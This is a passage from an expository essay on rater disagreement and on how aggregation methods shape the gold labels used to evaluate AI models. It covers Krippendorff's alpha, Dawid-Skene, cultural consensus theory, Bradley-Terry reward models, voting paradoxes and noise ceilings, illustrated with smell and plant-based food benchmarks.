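The two people who applied "fish" to more than 150 samples probably did not have an unusual sense of smell, since they also used the most words overall. Participants could describe the samples in their own words too. One did so for two samples and another for 803. Both had a better than average sense of smell, so Keller and Vosshall attribute the difference to behavior rather than perception.

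Subtracting each person's average rating removes some of these habits, but not all. Two people could perceive every smell identically, yet one might say "fish" at the faintest hint and the other only when the smell is overpowering. They would agree about mackerel and vanilla but disagree every time about a slightly fishy sample. Because this disagreement affects only some items, it becomes part of δ<sub>ij</sub>, just as a real difference in perception would.

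To compare how strong a taste is to different people, the psychologist Linda Bartoshuk promoted having them rate tastes and something unrelated, such as the loudness of tones, on the same scale. Suppose two people both rate the bitterness of PROP 60, but one rates a particular tone 30 and the other rates it 60. If the tone is equally loud to both, PROP tastes twice as bitter to the first person as to the second, even though they gave it the same rating. The method can also show that two people who give a taste different ratings perceive it as equally strong.

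This only works if hearing does not vary along with taste, which is plausible when a bitter receptor causes the difference. It also only works for strength, since doing the same for pleasantness would require a sound that everyone enjoys equally.

Companies that make food and fragrances often train a panel instead. The panel leader typically provides a reference sample for each word and has people practice until they use the words and the scale the same way. This should prevent confusion like the one over "musky".

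Training may also hide differences that matter. If a panel leader drops people who cannot smell a reference sample, the panel will agree about a molecule that part of the public can't smell. Bierling and colleagues accept that expert ratings are highly reliable, but point out that a ready-made list of words influences what people notice and that a few experts may not represent everyone. Many expert databases also omit how many people judged each odorant and how their judgments were combined.

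*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells how UCLA researchers sorted television programs by how violent they were and worked hard to get their raters to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgment few viewers would share. A retest would not have exposed the problem, because raters who follow a strict rule will follow it the second time as well.

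### Why an agreement score is not enough

Researchers often sum up disagreement in a single number. One of the most flexible is Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and copes with missing ratings. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement. If raters can only answer "like" or "dislike", it is how often two raters give the same item different answers. D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance, or how often two answers drawn at random from all the answers to all the items would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ratings on a scale, the calculation can give large gaps more weight than small ones.

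Suppose the two-group panel judges two odorants, and 60 people like each one and 40 dislike it. Two raters judging the same odorant disagree about 48% of the time, and two answers picked at random from both odorants differ about as often, so alpha is about 0. Alpha would also be about 0 if there were no groups and each of the 100 people liked each odorant on three days out of five. Alpha compares raters with each other, not with their own earlier answers, so it cannot distinguish a lasting split from indecision.

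Alpha also depends on which items are in the set. If we replace the second odorant with one that all 100 people dislike, alpha rises to 0.43, although nobody has changed their mind about the first.

James lists unclear instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the question as possible reasons for low agreement. These call for quite different responses, but the agreement score doesn't show which one applies. Comparing how well people agree with their own earlier judgments and with each other, as the New York researchers did, is much more informative.

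### Asking raters to check their own reasons

Retests are harder with text, which people may remember. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having people judge reasons as well as answers. Four people trained in computational linguistics read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one answer but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, all four saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense. An answer counted as an error if everyone who had given it for that pair now rejected their own explanation.

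In one pair of sentences, the first said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. The same rater later rejected that reasoning, presumably after noticing that the first sentence gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three raters accepted the reasoning, so a majority vote on the explanation would have kept the mistake.

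The raters did not stand by about 11% of their own explanations, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. Removing the answers that people no longer supported raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but an item still had 1.5 different answers on average. Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from mistakes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only explanations that most of the other raters accepted, alpha rose to 0.69. This higher figure is not necessarily better, because that filter also removes answers that the raters who gave them still believed.

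An unpopular answer was not a reliable sign of a mistake either. An earlier project had collected 100 people's answers to the same items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used these to rank their own raters' answers from least to most popular, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. Picking 100 answers at random would have found about 15 errors.

The method assumes that second thoughts are better than first ones, but someone who has just read three other explanations may have been talked out of a good answer. It is also less demanding than a retest, because a rater can agree that an explanation makes sense without being willing to give that answer again.

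Chew and colleagues used the same data to test whether the disagreement came from lasting differences between people. They modeled whether one person would accept another's explanation. In their estimates, acceptance varied most with the judge (1.16) and the item (0.94), and much less with the particular pairing of writer and judge (0.23) or the writer alone (0.02). They conclude that the raters had lasting interpretations of their own and that assuming a single truth for each item fits the data less well.

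These numbers support that conclusion only weakly. By Chew and colleagues' own test, differences between writers and between pairings should have been far larger than differences between items, but they were smaller. The largest number reflects how strict each judge was, which is a general habit, like giving high ratings on a slider. Some of the pairing effect may come from people approving their own explanations. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people could agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and they call their result evidence, not proof.

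### Correcting for inconsistent raters

An earlier method uses retests to correct the data before anyone scores a model. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, start from the idea that each person has a primary label for an item. This is the answer the person would give most often after judging the item many times with no memory of earlier answers. Let *p* be the probability that any one answer differs from it. With two possible answers, people contradict themselves on a retest when exactly one of their two answers differs from their primary label, so the rate of self-contradiction is

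r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share *s* of the raters gave a certain answer, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is

s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

The formula gives the right answer for both versions of the two-group panel. If the 60 and the 40 are lasting groups, nobody contradicts themselves, so *p* is zero and the split stays at 60 to 40. If all 100 people like the smell on three days out of five, they contradict themselves 48% of the time, so *p* is 0.4 and the corrected share who like the smell is 100%.

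Real panels usually fall in between. When raters judged the toxicity of a large set of online comments, they contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that had split them about 60 to 40. This gives a *p* of 0.176 and a corrected split of about 65 to 35. Random inconsistency pushes answers towards an even split, so a panel tends to look more divided than it is.

Gordon and colleagues then scored models against each person's estimated primary label instead of the majority answer. One model's ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 0.97 to 0.73. A hypothetical model that always gave the majority answer, and so matched the gold labels perfectly, also scored 0.73.

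The correction assumes that everyone is equally inconsistent about equally divisive comments. For questions with more than two options, it also assumes that when a person's answer differs from their primary label, it is equally likely to be any of the other options. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, where the most frequent answer is a reasonable guess at the primary label. The correction moved a model's measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the accuracy calculated from those most frequent answers.

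Many datasets contain no retests. For these, Gordon and colleagues estimate *p* from how badly a statistical model predicts each person's answers using patterns across all the raters. This estimate can be far off. For web pages rated for adult content, it gave an average *p* of 23%, compared with 5% from retests. It can also count a lasting opinion as noise if nobody else shares it, because other people's answers can't distinguish the two.

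### Using groups in place of retests

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds instead of retests. Older statistical models assume that each item has one correct label and treat people who often depart from the consensus as unreliable. NUTMEG allows each group of raters, such as an age group, to have its own correct label for each item. Any answer other than the group's label counts as "spamming", whether the rater gave it out of carelessness or conviction. The model starts with broad assumptions about how often people spam, then searches for the group labels and individual spamming rates that best explain all the answers.

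Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated raters, 80% of whom belonged to one group and 20% to another. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model. NUTMEG also recovered most of the smaller group's labels, but it needed a lot of data to do this for small groups. When the smaller group made up 30% of the raters, five ratings per item were enough to get 92% of its labels right, but at 10% even 15 ratings per item would not have been enough.

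The simulated raters suited the method because Ivey and colleagues programmed them to give their group's label whenever they were not spamming. Results with real raters were mixed. Language models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or raw ratings, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that disagreement about offensiveness in that dataset did not correspond to demographic groups.

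The NUTMEG paper acknowledges that real groups vary more than its model allows. For smell this would be a serious limitation, since two people from the same culture agree about pleasant smells barely more than two people from different cultures. Given the Hadza ratings of fish, with "Hadza" as the group, NUTMEG would have to choose one correct answer for the whole group. It would then count nearly half of the raters as spamming on that item, even if each of them would give the same answer every day for a year.

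## What is lost when many judgments become one answer?

NUTMEG keeps one answer for each group of raters. Most evaluations keep only one answer for everybody, usually the mean, the median or the most common answer. For the two-group panel, these are three different numbers.

### Mean, median or most common answer

The panel gave 30 ones, 10 twos, 20 fours and 40 fives. The mean is 3.3, the median (the middle rating when all 100 are in order) is 4, and the most common rating is 5. Each is the best single guess at the raters' answers under a particular measure of error. The table also includes 3, which nobody chose.

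| Single answer | Average squared error | Average error | Largest error | Raters who said something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.10 | 1.70 | 2 | 100 |
| 3.3 (mean) | 3.01 | 1.64 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 4 (median) | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3 | 80 |
| 5 (most common) | 5.90 | 1.70 | 4 | 60 |

The mean has the smallest squared error, and the median has the smallest average absolute error. The most common answer matches the most people exactly. An answer of 3 keeps the largest error as small as possible.

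An evaluator can't use statistics to decide which of these errors matters. Counting exact matches treats being wrong by four points about 30 people as no worse than being wrong by one point, while squared error treats it as 16 times worse. Choosing between these measures means judging how much it matters to serve somebody badly, and evaluators often make that choice by accepting their software's default.

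The mean also reflects changes in how strongly people feel that the median can miss. If the ten people who answered 2 came to loathe the smell and answered 1, the mean would fall to 3.2 but the median would stay at 4. This favors the mean, provided that one person's 1 represents about as much dislike as another's.

Still, combining ratings makes sense when one product has to serve everyone, as with the vegan sausage. Means are also fairly stable, which is partly why TasteBench favors panel averages. If 11 of the people who answered 4 had answered 2, the median would drop from 4 to 2, while the mean would fall only from 3.3 to 3.08.

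Small panels often can't support anything more detailed than a single answer. If an evaluator drew five raters at random from a large population with the same 60–40 split, most of the five would dislike the smell about 32% of the time. About 9% of the time, all five would agree, hiding the split. Combining answers can also remove noise. When Ivey and colleagues trained language models to predict politeness ratings, even majority voting often worked better than using the raw ratings.

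### Models that infer a hidden truth

A majority vote gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones, and Xu and Jurgens point out that the true experts may be outnumbered. A well-known alternative, which comes from work on medical records, is to estimate each observer's error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to do this even when nobody knows the true answers.

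Suppose raters label odorants "pleasant" or "unpleasant". The method works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer for each odorant as its provisional true label.
2. For each rater, work out how often they give each answer when the provisional label is "pleasant" and when it is "unpleasant". Also work out how common each label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each odorant, so that accurate raters count for more.
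4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true label of odorant *j* is *c* is proportional to

q<sub>c</sub> × π<sub>1</sub>(c, y<sub>1j</sub>) × π<sub>2</sub>(c, y<sub>2j</sub>) × …

Here q<sub>c</sub> is how common label *c* is, y<sub>1j</sub> is the first rater's answer, and π<sub>1</sub>(c, y<sub>1j</sub>) is how often that rater gives this answer when the true label is *c*. If a rater calls almost everything pleasant, the method learns to give little weight to their "pleasant" answers and a lot to their "unpleasant" ones.

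This is sensible if each item has a true label and raters make independent errors. It becomes a problem when a minority consistently disagrees with the majority. Suppose the two-group panel judges ten odorants. Everyone likes four of them and dislikes another four. The group of 60 finds the remaining two pleasant, and the group of 40 finds them unpleasant. Each person would give the same answers on any other day.

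By majority vote, six odorants are "pleasant" and four are "unpleasant". Judged against these labels, the 60 made no errors, while the 40 were wrong about two of the six pleasant odorants, an error rate of one in three. If the two divided odorants were really unpleasant, all 60 apparently perfect raters would have made the same mistake twice. The method therefore labels both odorants pleasant and treats the 40 as poor raters, even though their judgments were consistent. Repeating the steps doesn't change the result.

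The low marks also reduce these people's influence over other odorants. Suppose members of the larger group answer wrongly 2% of the time. When one of them calls a new odorant unpleasant, the odds that it is unpleasant rise by a factor of 49 (0.98 divided by 0.02). The same answer from a member of the smaller group raises the odds by a factor of only about 3, so it takes three or four members of the smaller group to match one member of the larger group.

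Ivey and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated panels made up of a larger and a smaller group. They tried five older methods, including Dawid and Skene's and simple majority voting. As the groups disagreed about more items, all five still recovered the larger group's views accurately but got worse at recovering the smaller group's. Ivey and colleagues warn that someone relying on such a method could wrongly conclude that they had hired bad raters.

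### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about, say, the medicinal uses of plants. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) considered a researcher who knows neither the right answers nor how much each person knows. Their approach, cultural consensus theory, estimates both from how often people agree.

For true-or-false questions, the theory assumes that person *i* knows a share D<sub>i</sub> of the answers, called their competence, and guesses the rest. Two people always match when both know the answer, and otherwise match half the time. The share of questions on which they match is therefore

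m<sub>ij</sub> = (1 + D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>) / 2

If Ana and Ben match on 86% of the questions, Ana and Cal on 81.5%, and Ben and Cal on 78%, their competences must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. We can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. The researcher then gives the most competent people the most weight when reconstructing the answer key. As few as four people can be enough to reconstruct it in familiar subjects, according to *Culture as Consensus*.

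Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, the theory includes a test for whether there is only one key. If there is, people's competences should explain all the agreement between them. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which finds the pattern that explains the most agreement, then the one that explains the most of what is left. A common rule of thumb is to accept a single key if the first pattern explains at least three times as much agreement as the second and nobody's competence is negative.

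The rule can miss a real split. In the ten-odorant example, two people from the same group agree on all ten odorants, and two people from different groups agree on eight. The first pattern is about 4.3 times as large as the second, so the panel passes. The estimated competences are about 0.94 for the larger group and 0.83 for the smaller one, although nobody guessed. The panel would fail only if the groups disagreed on more than about 27% of the odorants. Like Krippendorff's alpha, the result depends on which items the evaluator chose.

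Later versions of the theory allow several answer keys and estimate which one each person is using. For our panel, this could produce two keys that differ on two odorants, with everyone fully competent by their own key. These versions would also suit the Hadza ratings of fish better than NUTMEG does, because they infer the groups from the answers and don't require group membership to be specified in advance. However, each person has to judge many items, since a single like or dislike is very weak evidence of which key they are using.

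### When majority votes form a circle

Reward models turn votes between pairs of chatbot replies into a score for each reply. There may be no scores that fit the votes, even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with an old paradox. Here it is with a brief, a warm and a detailed reply:

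| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Brief | Warm | Detailed |
| One third | Warm | Detailed | Brief |
| One third | Detailed | Brief | Warm |

Two thirds of the raters prefer the brief reply to the warm one, two thirds prefer the warm one to the detailed one, and two thirds prefer the detailed one to the brief one. Whichever reply gets the highest score, there is another that two thirds of the raters prefer to it. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority vote only when there is no such cycle.

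By one estimate, about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle when there are three replies. With many replies a cycle becomes almost certain, but that result assumes that people's rankings vary randomly. Real preferences often have more structure. For example, there would be no cycles if raters differed only in their ideal reply length and each liked replies less the further they were from that length.

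### When weak preferences outvote strong ones

A vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 60 people would gain 1 point of benefit from reply A instead of reply B, and 40 people would lose 5 points. Reply A wins by 60 votes to 40, but its average effect is (60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4 points per person.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how this could do harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, so most users have a little less to read, but a few miss information they badly need.

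Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which reply has the higher average benefit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain part of the reason in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If each rater makes one comparison, a population with no preference can produce the same votes as one divided evenly between two strong, opposite preferences.

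Ratings on a scale contain this information, and a model fitted to them by minimizing squared error will learn the average. But averaging gives the most influence to whoever reports the most extreme feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Using ratings also brings back the problem of whether two people mean the same thing by the same number.

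### A voting rule inside preference learning

Developers usually convert comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The developer looks for the scores that best predict the votes. This treats all raters as if they were one person who sometimes makes mistakes.

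Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when raters have different preferences, the scores rank replies by Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a reply to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. When the scores fit as well as possible, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank replies in the order of their real win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly and a model free to give each reply any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

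A reply can lose under the Borda count even when most raters prefer it to each of the other replies. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies in the order A, C, B, and 40 rank them C, B, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 0% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 100% | – | 70% |

Reply C gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to both of the others. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label and discard the margins. The scores then rank replies by how many pairs they win, which is called the Copeland rule. A wins two pairs and C wins one, so this routine data-cleaning step would put A first instead of C.

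It isn't obvious that A should win, since 40 people rank it last and nobody ranks C last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable replies, and that critics have long complained this rewards blandness. But a broadly acceptable reply may be the right choice for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same reply.

C's lead also depends on B, which nobody ranks first, and that is harder to defend. Without B, A beats C by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues are particularly concerned about near-identical replies, because language models can produce endless paraphrases of the same answer. Adding a few more versions of B to the comparisons would increase C's lead even if nobody changed their mind.

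Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 people who want A claimed to prefer B to C, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C, and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each reply, so that developers can see conflicts between raters that a single score hides. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without labeling which was which. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model with one score per reply scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new method, which used the low end of each reply's range, did so 13% of the time. It recognized helpful replies with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

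### How far can the winner fall below the best average?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss of average benefit can be. In their model, each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each reply and usually votes for the one that benefits them more. A number β describes how closely votes follow benefits. At β = 5, a person chooses the more beneficial reply 73% of the time when it gives them 0.2 more benefit, and 99% of the time when it gives them a full point more.

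The distortion of a method is the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. If each person votes once and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

At β = 5 this is about 2.5. The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose, for example, that 11% of people get a benefit of 1 from reply A and nothing from any other reply, while the remaining 89% get nothing from A and 0.05 from each of the others. A's average benefit is about 0.11, and every other reply's is about 0.044. Yet each reply wins about half its votes against every other, because people with weak preferences vote almost at random, so the votes don't show that A has the highest average benefit.

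Standard preference learning can do worse than this minimum. For large β its distortion is at least about β, and at β = 5 it could be as high as 6.4. These figures apply when the developer picks the highest-scoring reply. Training usually also keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion possible, even with that restriction. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote, on average. In the cycle of brief, warm and detailed replies, it would give each one a third of the time. But *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the method's guarantee covers the average over the whole population, not particular groups of users.

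These results also apply to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models, and the site uses the same Bradley–Terry calculation to rank them. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. They derived this from worst cases and did not measure how much usefulness is lost in real rankings, so their conclusion is a reason to check a leaderboard but not evidence that its top model is bad.

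Collecting slightly more data from each rater could help. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. This requires datasets that record which votes came from the same person.

### Keeping model rankings stable

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better might settle for a ranking that doesn't change whenever the raters do. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid and Skene's method to produce such a ranking. It estimates each rater's error rates in the same way but doesn't force a final decision about each reply. A reply with a 70% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong gets 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 points. A model's score is its average over all its replies.

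Bonagiri and colleagues tested this by repeatedly dropping some raters and ranking the models again. Raters disagreed most in the MT-Bench dataset, where 65 people judged replies from six models and were unanimous about only 17% of the replies. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority voting, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 under STABLEVAL.

This is a small improvement, and STABLEVAL and majority voting ranked the six models in the same order when all the raters were included. On two other datasets, each with only two systems to compare, no method's ranking ever changed. On a set of medical summaries with two raters, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than majority voting, probably because two people provide too little information to estimate each rater's error rates.

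Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could obscure genuine minority views. The partial points do not prevent this, because they reflect doubt about which single answer is correct. In the ten-odorant example there would be almost no doubt, so STABLEVAL would treat both divided odorants as pleasant. A model that called them unpleasant would get almost no credit, even though 40 of the 100 raters would agree with it on each one.

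## What does a good score mean when raters agree so little?

A model that always sided with the majority could still get a low score if the majority's answer depended on who was on the panel. Before drawing conclusions from a score, an evaluator needs to know how much the combined answer would change with different raters, and how well people would do on the same test.

### How dependable is an average?

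A common check is to split the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings of every item, and measure how closely the two sets of averages agree. Researchers call this agreement split-half reliability. If it is high, another panel of similar people would probably produce similar averages. Evaluators also use it to estimate a reliability ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the human data.

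Larger panels have more reliable averages, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. Let *r* be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. The reliability of the average of *k* raters is then

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This follows from treating *r* as the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from the items, and the remaining 1 − r as the share that comes from the raters. Averaging *k* raters leaves the items' part unchanged and divides the raters' part by *k*, so the items' share becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

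On TasteBench, the benchmark of plant-based foods, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.077. Alpha is close enough to *r* for a rough calculation:

| Number of raters averaged | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

A hundred people who barely agree with one another can therefore produce an average that another hundred would largely reproduce.

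The formula gives the same result whatever causes the disagreement. Averaging over people shrinks both a rater's lasting departure on an item (δ<sub>ij</sub>) and their passing error (e<sub>ijt</sub>), while averaging one person's repeated ratings shrinks only the error. So a reliable average is not evidence that the disagreement behind it is noise.

In a larger study, *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) showed 8,382 people photos of food and asked how good or bad each dish would probably taste, smell, feel and sound. Each of the 2,987 photos received about 22 ratings. The reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.10 (for sound) to 0.19 (for smell), but the reliability of each photo's average rating ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. Ishraq and colleagues treat the higher figures as the ones that matter, because their model learns from averages.

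That is reasonable for a model that predicts averages, but it would be little help in predicting individuals' ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always answered 3.89, the overall mean for taste, would typically miss a rater's answer by 1.08 points. The published figures imply that a model that predicted every photo's true average would still miss by about 0.98.

The model that always answered 3.89 would be off from the photos' average ratings by only about half a point. This could pass for a good result, even though the model could not tell one dish from another. Ishraq and colleagues ran into this problem when an early training method made their model's ratings collapse towards a single value. They recommend judging models by correlation, which rewards telling dishes apart, rather than by the size of the error.

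### What TasteBench found

TasteBench consists of 935 pairs of plant-based products of the same kind, such as two burgers. The model has to pick the one more like the animal-based version. The right answer is the product with the higher average similarity rating, based on at least 100 ratings per product. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

Thomas and colleagues scored the raters in a similar way. They checked how often each person put two products in the same order as the average of everyone else, using only products that the person had tasted.

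| Comparison | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| One rater and another rater | 54.7% |
| Median rater and the panel average | 65.0% |
| Best model and the panel average, on pairs that raters tasted | 66.1% |
| Best model and the panel average, on all 935 pairs | 68.3% |

The estimated reliability ceiling is 82.5%. The best model combined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given each product's ingredients and photo, with a statistical model trained on the ratings of other products.

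Only the 66.1% score is directly comparable with the median rater's 65.0%. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 60.4% to 71.6%, so the two are effectively tied. Gemini was also inconsistent. On its own, it scored 65.4% in the main results but 63.9% in a rerun, and the researchers report that it changed its answer on about 29% of the pairs between runs.

The best model's accuracy also varies widely between foods. It got 83% of the pairs right for milk, which made up 153 of the 935 pairs, but only 33% for nuggets. Counting all 24 kinds of food equally lowers its overall score from 68.3% to 64.1%.

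### Do these numbers make the average the right target?

Thomas and colleagues conclude that they do. The numbers show that the panel average is dependable, but not why individuals differ from it.

Suppose for every pair of products, 65% of people find one more similar to meat and 35% choose the other. A typical rater then matches the panel's order 65% of the time, and two raters chosen at random agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. Both figures are very close to what TasteBench found.

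As with the two-group panel, these figures would be the same whether 65% of people always preferred the more popular product or each person picked it 65% of the time. In the first case, a model that always gave the panel's order would be wrong about 35 people in every 100, however often they tasted the food. In the second, it would give everybody's most frequent answer.

NECTAR's raters came on two separate days, which would have allowed a retest, but TasteBench does not report how consistently each person rated the same product. Some of the disagreement probably lasts, since genes affect how bitter people find some foods, though their effect on judgments of similarity is unknown.

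Even a company choosing one product for everyone might want to know more than the average rating. A burger that a third of people can't tell from beef and the rest find unconvincing could have a lower average than one that everybody finds middling, and still sell better.

The best model would also predict any one person's judgments poorly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the pairs, it would agree with a randomly chosen rater about 55% of the time, no more often than another rater would. The real figure is probably a little higher, because the model is more likely to make mistakes on pairs where people are evenly split.

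### How firm is the ceiling?

Thomas and colleagues describe their ceiling as approximate, and a perfect model would probably exceed it. Suppose the correct order for a pair is the one an unlimited number of raters would give, and each half of a panel gets it right 90% of the time. If the two halves make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 82% of pairs. But a model that always gave the correct order would match either half 90% of the time. Comparing two noisy averages therefore understates how well a model without noise could do.

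A model can be useful well below the ceiling. Thomas and colleagues consider a company that has many possible recipes and tests only the 5% that a model rates highest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, these recipes should beat the average recipe by

(σ / μ) × ρ × 2.06

Here σ / μ is the spread of the recipes' similarity scores divided by their mean, and ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and the panel's averages. For burgers, the spread is 0.19 and the correlation is 0.81, so the gain is 32%. Thomas and colleagues call this figure illustrative, partly because they measured the spread among products already on the market.

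Burgers were also one of the model's best categories. For bacon, the correlation was 0.24, which would give a gain of only 9%. For nuggets it was negative, so going by the model's favorites would select worse nuggets than choosing at random. Each of these correlations comes from only ten products, so a company would need more data before trusting or rejecting the model for a particular food.

### Two misleading ceilings for smell

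A ceiling can be badly wrong if the evaluator calculates it for a different target than the one the model predicts. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on two sets of smell ratings: Keller and Vosshall's, with 55 raters, and Sagar, with only three raters, who each judged 160 odorants. On average, the models' predictions correlated with the mean ratings at 0.17 to 0.22 in the first dataset and 0.25 to 0.35 in the second.

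Taleb and colleagues estimated how high these correlations could have been by correlating each person's ratings with the mean of the whole panel, then averaging the results. This gave ceilings of 0.28 for the New York data and 0.70 for the Sagar data. They concluded that the models were already fairly close to the ceiling on the New York data but had more room to improve on the Sagar data, which were less noisy.

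One problem is that each person's ratings are part of the mean. If all three people in a panel answered at random, each person's ratings would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the mean, because they make up a third of it. In a panel of 55, the correlation would be only 0.13.

A more serious problem is that the models had to predict averages, which are much steadier than the individuals used to calculate the ceiling. We can roughly correct for both problems. If *c* is the average correlation between a person and a mean that includes them, then

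c² = r + (1 − r) / k

Solving this for *r* gives the reliability of a single rater, and the Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average rating. The highest possible correlation with a noisy average is the square root of its reliability, because a perfect model would add no noise.

| | New York data | Sagar |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 55 | 3 |
| Published ceiling | 0.28 | 0.70 |
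| Reliability of a single rater | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Reliability of the average | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Corrected ceiling for predicting the average | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The corrected figures are approximate because they are based on averages over many words. But they reverse the original conclusion. The New York averages are the more dependable target, and the models were far from the limit.

The New York ceiling also varies from word to word. For pleasantness, Taleb and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between individuals and the mean, which implies a corrected ceiling of about 0.97. For "warm", the correlation was 0.17, barely above the 0.13 expected from random answers. The corrected ceiling for "warm" is about 0.6, so even the average of 55 people is an unreliable gold label for it.

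### When lasting differences count as noise

Correlating individuals with the mean makes more sense if the evaluator is scoring a model against individuals. The correlation then estimates how well a model could do if it gave the same answer for everyone. But calling this estimate a noise ceiling treats every departure from the mean as noise.

Suppose the two-group panel rates a set of odorants, the 40 like exactly what the 60 dislike, and everyone would give the same ratings if asked again. The larger group determines the order of the averages, so each of the 60 has a correlation of 1 with the mean and each of the 40 has a correlation of −1. The average correlation, and therefore the "noise ceiling", is (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2, even though the ratings contain no noise. A model given each person's group could score 1.

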